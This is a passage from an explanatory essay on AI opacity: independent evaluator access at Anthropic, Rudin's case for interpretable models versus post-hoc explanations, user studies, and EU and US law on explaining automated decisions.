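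Anthropic gave METR increasing access to its information in 2026. For one review in March, METR received a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of a report (METR, 2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

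In November, METR published two reports based on this closer access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

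Readers of such a review face opacity by secrecy again, since they have to trust the auditor's judgement of evidence they can't see. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a poor basis for safety standards. A financial auditor can check accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public so that others can examine the reasoning. Anthropic responds to such demands by saying that some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

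METR's agreement with Anthropic allows it to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report said so. For the November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

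## Must a system be comprehensible before it is used for serious decisions?

An auditor can establish that a system performs well without being able to explain how it works. A hospital, bank or court must then decide whether to use it. Rudin wants them to choose an interpretable model instead. Other writers would accept a black box with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Still others would rely on test results, as doctors do when they prescribe a medicine whose mechanism nobody knows.

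### Could an explanation replace the model?

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Suppose a bank judges loan applications with a complicated model, and a consultant builds a simple model to explain it. If the simple model gives the same result as the complicated one for every possible applicant, the bank no longer needs the complicated one. If the two differ, the explanation is wrong for some applicants. If they agreed on 90 per cent of 10,000 applicants, the explanation would be wrong for 1,000 of them.

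The bank could find those 1,000 by comparing the two models' outputs. It would have more trouble noticing that the simple model had based the right output on the wrong facts, as ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS may have done when it used race. Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

This argument works against explanations of a whole model, but an explanation of one decision can be perfectly accurate without replacing the model. Under the points system described earlier, having neither a job nor a home guarantees a refusal. That fully explains why the bank refused an applicant who had neither, though the bank can't use it to decide about an applicant who has a job. Rudin describes a similar lending model with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. A refused applicant needs to see only the rule she met.

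Explanations of this kind are hard to find for neural networks, and Barceló and colleagues' results suggest that nobody may be able to confirm one for a large network. Most post-hoc methods produce only approximate explanations, and Rudin's argument does apply to those.

### Three rules that match COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example of an interpretable alternative is the CORELS rule list shown earlier, whose three rules predict arrest from a defendant's age, sex and number of prior offences. On data from Broward County, the list's rates of false alarms and missed arrests are similar to those of COMPAS.

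CORELS stands for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists. The algorithm looks for the list with the smallest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 10 mistakes per 1,000 defendants. Trying every possible list could take longer than the universe will last, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out huge groups of lists without examining them. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

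The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence for Rudin's case than it looks, because its maker describes COMPAS as a fairly simple formula too. The comparison suggests that courts don't need a long questionnaire and a secret method, but it isn't evidence that three rules can do as well as a neural network.

A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted which borrowers would default, and then to explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead entered an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each group of facts about the borrower. Interpretable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and the team's model won a prize.

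Rudin also draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by studying the results of models it could understand, and finding and correcting errors in the data. Comparing algorithms on fixed data leaves out this advantage.

Rudin suggests that simple models do so well because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. A test on 1,000 people, for instance, usually can't distinguish a model that is right 70 per cent of the time from one that is right 69 per cent of the time. Rudin calls the models within such a margin the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. This is a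 reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given task.

Later work supports Rudin on data with meaningful columns, with some exceptions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly when the dataset is small. They lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many facts. Developers can add terms for those combinations, but each one makes the model harder to read. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for the fewest possible terms took significantly longer to train.

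A model can also be only partly readable. *findr* (2026) describes a credit-risk model that adds a neural network's correction to an ordinary formula. On one set of home loans, the formula explained the decisions almost completely. On two other datasets, one of them from Taiwan, the decisions also depended on the network. A lender could print the formula in every case, but an applicant in Taiwan might learn little from it about why she was refused.

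### Two proposed mandates

Rudin offers two possible rules for policymakers:

- For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may use a black box if an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists.
- Anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

Suppose a hospital has a neural network that detects 92 per cent of cases of a disease, and a points system that detects 90 per cent with the same number of false alarms. Under the first mandate, someone has to decide whether 90 per cent and 92 per cent count as "the same level". Under the second, the hospital publishes both figures and has to defend its choice.

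The first mandate also requires someone to look for an interpretable model. Rudin puts this burden on the companies that sell black boxes, and suggests treating the sale of a black box as false advertising when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. But a company that searches half-heartedly may not find one. Rudin complains that researchers already have an incentive to tune rival methods badly, because journals prefer papers that report large improvements. Companies would have a similar incentive to tune interpretable models badly under either mandate. Regulators could let outsiders search too, but the outsiders would need the training data, which may be private.

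Interpretable models take more work from analysts and experts in the field, though Rudin thinks the extra work costs less than a flawed model would. Rudin also concedes that a mandate could discourage companies from useful work if regulators applied it too broadly.

### Images and language

A loan application consists of named facts that a rule can refer to, but an image consists of pixels, and a rule about pixel number 40,512 would be meaningless to people. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images, and proposes changing the networks instead of replacing them.

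The last part of a prototype network compares pieces of a new image with typical pieces of training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it might match the bird's head to the head of one known sparrow and its throat to that of another. It then adds up the similarities, weighting some more than others, and chooses the species with the highest total. The matches are part of the calculation, so they are not post-hoc explanations. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

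A birdwatcher can check whether the two heads look alike, but can't see why the network scored them as similar, because the network learned its measure of similarity during training. *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* (2026) adds that prototype networks need special training and are difficult to build from existing networks. It also discusses concept bottleneck models, which estimate attributes such as wing colour and then predict from them. These models work only as well as people can describe the relevant visual differences in words, which is a serious limit in specialised fields.

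Researchers have tried a similar design for language. An ordinary language model calculates a score for each possible next token directly from its internal state. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the calculation passes through a layer of labelled concepts, and each score is the sum of the concepts' contributions plus one further term. A developer might see that the concept "medicine" added 3 to the score for "physician" and "formal writing" added 1.

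These contributions are exact, but they describe only the last step. A deep network still determines how strongly each concept is present, and the further term's contribution isn't tied to any concept. OpenAI's sparse models, described earlier, make more of the computation traceable, but they need far more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability.

Rudin's mandates apply to tasks, though, so a bank couldn't avoid them by choosing a language model. If it used one to judge applications made up of 20 numbers, it would still have to compare the results with those of a simple formula.

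### Explanations after the fact

A common kind of post-hoc explanation describes how a model behaves close to one input. The method makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. For network B, the small network that returns the difference between its two inputs, the formula near (0.3, 0.8) is x2 − x1. It correctly predicts that raising x1 to 0.4 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.4. But once x1 passes 0.8, raising it further increases the output, so somebody who still relied on the formula there would get the direction of the effect wrong.

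Saliency maps highlight the areas of an image that most influenced a network's output. Rudin objects that they don't show what the network did with those areas. In one example, a picture of a dog produced nearly the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that doctors can still benefit from them. Human experts often give reasons that don't match the process by which they reached a judgement, and people rely on those reasons anyway. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false.

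Their main evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used AI to look for lung lesions in chest x-rays. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Another study, by Wang and Yin, found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if the input changed.

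Critics reply with evidence that explanations can be convincing without being faithful to how a system works. Hatherley and colleagues report much of this evidence themselves. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained networks. Other researchers found that people trusted a system about as much when its explanations contained no information. Explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept whatever a system told them, and in one study people and AI together performed worse with explanations than without them.

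Explanations may also fail at the task doctors most need them for. Rudin, however, thinks that an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem with one network for detecting pneumonia. The network had picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which referred to the type of machine.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations expose such problems. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. As the title indicates, the researchers doubt that explanations help people who don't already know which signal to look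 for. If they are right, Rudin gave post-hoc methods too much credit in the pneumonia case.

The radiologists' better results don't show that the saliency maps were faithful. A map could improve a diagnosis by getting the radiologist to look again at one part of the lung. If trials show that the map helps, that is a good reason to use it. Hatherley and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk of overreliance. For example, developers could require doctors to decide for themselves first, or to wait 30 seconds before seeing the AI's judgement.

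Faithfulness matters more to someone who has to act on the explanation. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money, when he really fears it would change his own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but the manager will still refuse an employee who then finds the money. An unfaithful explanation can waste a loan applicant's efforts in the same way.

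A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem. It describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as having $5,000 less debt and 50 per cent more savings. The bank can confirm this by running the model on the altered application. Rudin objects that there are usually several such changes, and the bank doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant. She might find it easier to get a job that pays $500 more a week, so a single counterfactual is accurate but incomplete as an explanation.

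### Medicines and telescopes

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that medicine often has to rely on careful trials because its theories of disease are incomplete, and that demanding an explanation from AI could mean giving up accuracy that would help patients.

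Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend a general version of this view, called computational reliabilism, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* They hold that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. People can learn whether it does from tests, its record in use and experts, without understanding how it works. Durán and Jongsma add that a doctor with a trustworthy result must still work out what to do for the patient.

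Astronomers have used an opaque method in this way. In a search of images from the Hubble Space Telescope, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a neural network. The network then searched the whole archive and flagged 2,487 possible new trails. Scientists examined them and confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder consider this a reliable use of a black box. The scientists' checking was essential, since nearly a third of the flagged trails went unconfirmed.

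Doboszewski and Elder apply the lesson to the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide group of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. Its researchers collect data faster than they can analyse it. The image they published in 2024 used data from 2018. Neural networks could speed up the work, and Doboszewski and Elder set four conditions for trusting them:

- The training data covers a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
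- Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
- They test the method in an area that they have already explored by other means.
- Its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough when astronomers look again at a familiar object at a familiar level of detail, but they also need the fourth when they go beyond what anyone has seen before. For example, PRIMO, a machine-learning method, made the black hole image about twice as sharp. It learned from simulations and relied on earlier estimates of the black hole's mass, some of them from the same 2017 data. Its agreement with the earlier image is therefore weak support, and Doboszewski and Elder would not treat the extra detail as reliable.

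### What a good record leaves out

A system's past accuracy may not predict how well it will work when conditions change. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that learned from 2,000 simulated universes, containing about a million galaxies, to estimate the amount of matter in a universe from a single galaxy. It was accurate to within about 10 per cent, but it failed when researchers gave it galaxies from a different simulation program. Because the network was opaque, they couldn't easily tell why. A hospital may face the same problem when it buys new x-ray machines. If its network has learned to associate the word "portable" on x-rays with pneumonia, the network could become less accurate even though the patients' lungs are no different.

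A drug trial may also fail to predict results under new conditions, such as when a drug tested on adults is given to children. But the drug itself stays the same, whereas a company can update an AI model every few weeks, and each new version may need its own tests.

Rare failures are another difficulty, because even thousands of tests can miss them. Wood and Rebera add that users of an opaque system may not know what kinds of mistakes it could make, so they can't restrict its use to avoid them. In their example, a security service uses AI to identify threats, and the system flags an unarmed person. An officer who watches the footage can see the mistake. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, there may be no time for anyone to intervene.

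Wood and Rebera think people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good practical judgement and know enough about what the systems do. These help most when the person has her own evidence, as the officer does. A clerk who sees only a risk score has much less to judge by.

Another objection, from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), is that people need explanations from institutions with power over them so that they can protect their interests by planning around the rules and challenging mistakes. Evidence that a lending model is right 95 per cent of the time doesn't help an applicant find out whether it is wrong about her. The comparison with aspirin is least helpful here, because a patient who takes aspirin wants the same thing as her doctor and can refuse the pill, while a loan applicant has no choice about how the bank assesses her.

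Banks also struggle to meet the condition of independent checks. Astronomers can look again at an image, and doctors can compare an AI's reading of an x-ray with a biopsy or a later scan. A bank sees whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but never learns whether those it refused would have. Courts have the same problem with defendants they keep in jail.

Lending and bail are therefore the best cases for Rudin's answer. The data come in columns with clear meanings, simple models often do about as well as complex ones, and people refused a loan or bail have a strong claim to be told why. Reading x-rays is a better case for relying on tests, as long as the hospital keeps checking the results.

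### Does seeing the workings help?

Rudin's case assumes that people can make good use of a model they understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model varied.

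In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-fact formula were clearly best at guessing the model's predictions. But they were no more likely to follow those predictions than people with the eight-fact black box, although most participants would have done better by copying the model.

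The last apartment was a trap, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, as much as for 350 square feet of floor space, so it greatly overestimated the price. People who could see this formula corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. The later experiments examined why:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the formula affect how well people corrected the mistake? |
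|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | They did worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the United States | They did worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people received a warning about unusual apartments | They did worse without the warning, with no significant difference when they had it |

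Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the formula gave them so much to look at, and the warning's effect fits that explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw the full eight-fact formula also did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

These results apply to members of the public using one kind of model for one task. The researchers, however, could see from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to invent an apartment on which it would fail. An inspector with time to study a formula may therefore find faults that a busy user misses. This is a reason to use interpretable models, but not to show judges all the coefficients.

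The second experiment repeated the first with new participants and got similar results. A later study by another team, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), used a different design, in which people predicted demand for rental bikes with the help of a model. Those who could see the model's workings had an average error of 108.75, against 115.90 for those who couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

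Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people an interpretable model of bike rentals, deliberately made worse by training it on too little data. It predicted, for example, that more people would rent bikes in high winds. Participants saw graphs of how each factor affected the prediction and practised on 16 cases with feedback. Their average error was then 99.31, compared with the model's 120.56. They were also able, 33 per cent of the time, to identify where the model was unreliable, about twice as often as they would have by guessing.

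This result is more encouraging, but nobody in the study used the same model as a black box. Participants may have outperformed the model because of the feedback, or because they already knew that people avoid cycling in strong winds. Kruschel and colleagues also found that an AI assistant answering questions about the model helped no more than a page of written guidance.

The form of an interpretable model matters too. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether people understand rules or weighted formulas better. In its experiment, 340 people used rules, weights or both to work out a model's decisions about wine quality and whether mushrooms were edible. They were worse at working out what would change a decision than at predicting it. A refused applicant who receives a formula has to do the harder task, so she may still need someone to tell her what would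 change the decision.

### Interpretable and still secret

An interpretable model is simple enough to understand, but its owner can still keep it secret. A defendant who can't see the three CORELS rules is no better off than one who can't see COMPAS. Post-hoc explanations can make a complex model easier to understand, and some methods need only inputs and outputs, so outsiders can try them on a secret model if the owner allows enough queries. The explanation is still only an approximation, like ProPublica's. Testing a system makes it neither simpler nor less secret, but it may make understanding unnecessary for some uses if the owner lets independent testers run the system and publish what they find.

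Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, try to give people accurate reasons while keeping the model secret. They worry that lenders will avoid interpretable models if each explanation helps a rival copy them. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. If it tells one applicant that rule, a rival learns how it treats all such people. Zhong and colleagues would have the bank add details that are true of the applicant, for example that it refuses people aged 20 or under with an income below $5,000. Their algorithm chooses the details so that the explanation covers as few other people as possible.

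They count this explanation as completely faithful, because the bank does refuse everyone who fits the description. They point out that the bank could have split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for older people without changing any decision. But the explanation could seriously mislead a 20-year-old. She might reasonably wait until her next birthday and apply again with the same income, and the bank would refuse her again.

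## What does the law require when a decision cannot be explained?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by automated means. The EU's highest court interpreted that phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* on 27 February 2025. If an EU lender gave the 20-year-old an explanation that led her to wait pointlessly for her birthday, it may well fall short of what the court requires.

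### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the judgment. The operator relied on an automated credit check by the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was in fact good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and she took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority.

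An Austrian court eventually ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not telling CK how it reached its assessment, or at least by not sufficiently explaining why it couldn't. That ruling was final, but the court that had to enforce it didn't know what information the agency had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice.

A company that automatically assesses a customer's credit must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and how. Sending the algorithm or describing every step in the calculation isn't enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell the customer how much the result would have changed with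 different data.

The ruling therefore requires more than disclosure. Even if Dun & Bradstreet had emailed CK its formula, she might have understood no more than before.

The Court's suggestion is easy to follow for the points system described earlier. An applicant with savings and a clean record has 4 of the 5 points she needs, so the bank can tell her that owning a home would have given her the fifth. The bank can do nearly as well with the loan network. Finding the smallest change that would reverse a refusal may be very hard for a large network, but checking any one change takes a single run. If the bank enters a higher income and gets an approval, it can truthfully report that result, even if none of its engineers knows why the decision changed.

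Telling applicants this directly also means they don't have to work it out from a model's rules or weights, which people in the *Rules or Weights?* experiment found hard.

The duty to describe the principles "actually applied" is harder to meet. A simple model fitted afterwards to imitate a network may describe principles that the network doesn't follow. Even the printed formula in *findr*, the 2026 credit model described earlier, would sometimes leave out the part of the reason that comes from the network's correction.

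Current methods can therefore show which data a network used and what would have changed its answer, but they can't reliably explain how it combined the data. The Court didn't say whether an explanation without that last part is enough. It wrote only that information about how different data would have changed the result "could" be appropriate, which leaves national courts to decide what else a company with an opaque model must provide.

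### Who gets to see the trade secret

Companies can still claim that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data. Under the ruling, a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that a country can't have a law that, as a rule, denies people access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

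The judges in Loomis's case let the vendor keep its formula secret. CK can't insist on seeing the agency's formula either, but a public official can check whether it is really a secret and whether the agency's account of it is true.

Giving a trade secret to an official works best when the official can understand it. If a bank hands over the 12,301 numbers in its loan network, the official will know no more than the bank's engineer, who couldn't state the network's rules. The official could run the network on altered applications to check the bank's claims about what would have changed a decision. But a procedure for weighing trade secrets can't produce an explanation that the company doesn't have.

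### The AI Act and its moving dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that companies use to assess credit or choose job applicants. It distinguishes between a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring system is a deployer. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Three of its articles deal with what different people may learn:

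| Article | Who may learn something | What they may learn | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer | How accurate the system is, what its known risks are and how to interpret its output | From 2 December 2027 for most listed uses |
| 86 | A person whom a decision harms | What part the system played and the main elements of the decision | Unclear before 2 December 2027 |
| 92 | The European Commission | How a general-purpose model behaves, with access to the model if necessary | Since 2 August 2026 |

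The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. The European Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amendment, which covers AI used in credit assessment, took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules have until 2 August 2028.

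Article 86 covers only high-risk systems on the Act's list, and a refused applicant probably can't rely on it before the rules for those systems take effect. A lawyer could argue that it already applies, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It doesn't ban systems that nobody understands, and a provider can meet much of this requirement with test results. For example, it could tell the bank that 12 in 100 borrowers with a score of 70 failed to repay, and that the score is less reliable for people under 25. The bank would then know how much to rely on a score without knowing how the network calculates it.

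Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills a gap in the GDPR, whose rules on automated decisions apply only when no person is meaningfully involved. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Article 86 also lets a person ask for an explanation when a bank employee considered the score along with other factors and made the decision herself. The bank must answer, but if it bought the system, it may know only what the provider's instructions contain.

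Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested aren't enough, or when it is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. The office can ask for access through a programming interface (API) or other technical means, including source code. Article 74 gives national authorities similar powers over high-risk systems and also covers training data. These authorities can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have failed.

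These powers let regulators overcome secrecy. But an official who uses them to examine a large language model will have the same difficulty understanding how it works as the researchers who built it, and will mostly have to rely on tests.

### An insulin pump and two presumptions

Someone injured by a product usually wants compensation rather than the explanation CK wanted. A court may be able to award compensation even if nobody can explain what went wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), sets out how, explicitly counts software as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if the manufacturer was careful.

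The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A product that reached the market in November 2026 stays under the old law, which dates from 1985. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Claimants will sue under those national laws, so residents of a country that misses the deadline may be without the new rules for a time.

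Suppose a man with diabetes buys an insulin pump in 2027, and a trained network in the pump sets his insulin doses. One evening, after he goes for a run, the pump gives him a dose, his blood sugar falls sharply, and he faints and breaks his wrist. He thinks the network miscalculated the effect of the run, but the manufacturer thinks he skipped dinner.

He has to prove that the pump was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The x-ray proves the damage. If the pump had emptied its whole reservoir into him at once, the court would presume a defect because the malfunction was obvious. But the dose was within the pump's normal range, so he needs evidence about the software, and the manufacturer holds that evidence.

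Article 9 deals with the manufacturer's secrecy. The man must first make his claim plausible, perhaps with hospital records and the pump's log. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, complaints from other users and the version of the network that chose the dose. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider the manufacturer's trade secrets, which it can protect, for instance, by letting only the man's lawyers and expert see certain files. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which should discourage replies like the 30 million pages in Pasquale's example.

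If the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump is defective. Fainting is a typical result of too much insulin, so the court can also presume that the defect caused the fall, and the manufacturer may lose the case.

Now suppose that the manufacturer discloses everything, including the weights. The man's expert can recalculate the dose exactly but can't find out why the network produced it, so she runs the network on 1,000 recorded evenings from similar patients. When a patient has just exercised, it calculates doses that contain on average 50% more insulin than medical guidelines recommend.

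Article 10 applies if the man still faces excessive difficulties despite the disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. He then has to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused his injury, and the court must presume whichever of these he couldn't prove, or both. The expert's test is the kind of evidence he needs, and she can carry it out without understanding the network. She shouldn't rely only on a rival pump being safer, because a better product doesn't by itself make this one defective.

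The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. For example, it might show from the man's glucose readings that his blood sugar would have fallen just as far with the recommended dose. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Pointing out that nobody could explain the network wouldn't be enough, because the expert discovered the overdosing by running the network on old records, and the manufacturer could have done the same before selling the pump.

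Nor can the manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect arrived in a later software update, if it controlled the update.

The court has to deal with secrecy before it applies the presumption for complex cases, because that presumption helps a claimant who faces difficulties "despite the disclosure of evidence". Otherwise the claimant might benefit from a presumption about a product that the manufacturer's records would have explained.

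How much the man gains will depend on judges, since the directive doesn't define "excessive difficulties" or state how likely a defect must be. One court might accept 1,000 recorded evenings as enough, while another might want data from his own pump. He also has to pay an expert before he knows whether he will win.

CK could not have used the directive, because it does not cover the loss of a phone contract. It covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of personal data files. The European Commission had also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI, which might have helped people who suffered other kinds of harm, such as discrimination, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

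### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, entitles people to a statement of specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit or makes the terms of an existing account worse. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination, which lenders are less likely to risk if they must explain their decisions. It also wanted to help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes.

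Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to state its principal reasons. The lender can't just tell an applicant that she didn't meet its internal standards or didn't score highly enough. The reasons must be the factors it actually considered, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The regulation's official interpretations give the example "age of automobile". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the age of her car counted against her.

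This requires less than the European ruling, and lenders have little reason to complain that it exposes trade secrets, because an applicant can't reconstruct the formula from learning that her car and her debts counted against her.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, concluded in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders get no exemption when their models are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a decision. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if this means it can't give specific and accurate reasons, and its failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A footnote adds that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check that these are accurate, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

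That reading comes close to Rudin's first mandate, because it would prohibit lenders from using a black box, however accurate, if they couldn't find out why it had rejected an applicant.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave general reasons. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, and it was limiting its own enforcement to what the law requires. The bureau didn't criticize the circular's reasoning in the notice, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

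The duty to give reasons remains. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers who represent consumers, pointed out in an article (NCLC, 2025) that the act, Regulation B and its official interpretations were unchanged, and that lawyers could still use the circular's arguments in court. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but the circular's conclusion rests on the text of Regulation B, which anyone can read. The bureau did amend Regulation B in 2026. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, lists changes to the rules on disparate impact (practices that seem neutral but disadvantage a group), discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, but none to the duty to give reasons.

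A lender that tells an applicant its model is too complicated to explain is therefore still taking a legal risk, but the bureau is less likely than before to pursue such a case.

### What is a principal reason?

Complexity also makes it harder to decide which reasons are the principal ones. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than 45 risk points. Its model gives an applicant 20 points for a new job, 10 for a low income, 10 for high debts, and another 30 for having a low income and high debts together, for a total of 70.

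One way to rank the reasons is to remove each disadvantage from her application and see how far the total falls. Another is to start with an applicant who has none of them, add each one alone, and see how far the total rises.

| Disadvantage | Fall when removed from her application | Rise when added to an application with none |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 40 | 10 |
| High debts | 40 | 10 |
| New job | 20 | 20 |

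Her new job is the least important reason by the first method and the most important by the second. If the lender reports it as the principal reason, she may stay in the job for two years and reapply, but she will still have 50 points and the lender will refuse her again. Removing either of the other two reasons would lower her total to 30.

Nothing about the model in this example is hidden, and anyone can calculate its scores by hand. The ambiguity arises because the extra 30 points depend on two facts together. Regulation B's official interpretations let lenders choose how to select reasons. The methods they describe compare an applicant's score on each factor with other people's scores on that factor. This suits a points system, where each factor has its own score, but in a neural network the effect of nearly every factor depends on the others.

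States can add their own requirements. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If a bank refuses a customer, it will also have to show her all the data that the AI used and let her correct mistakes. This would help someone like Glenn Rodríguez find a mistake on his form. But he would still need someone to run the model again to prove that the mistake had changed the result.

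### When nobody meant it and nobody foresaw it

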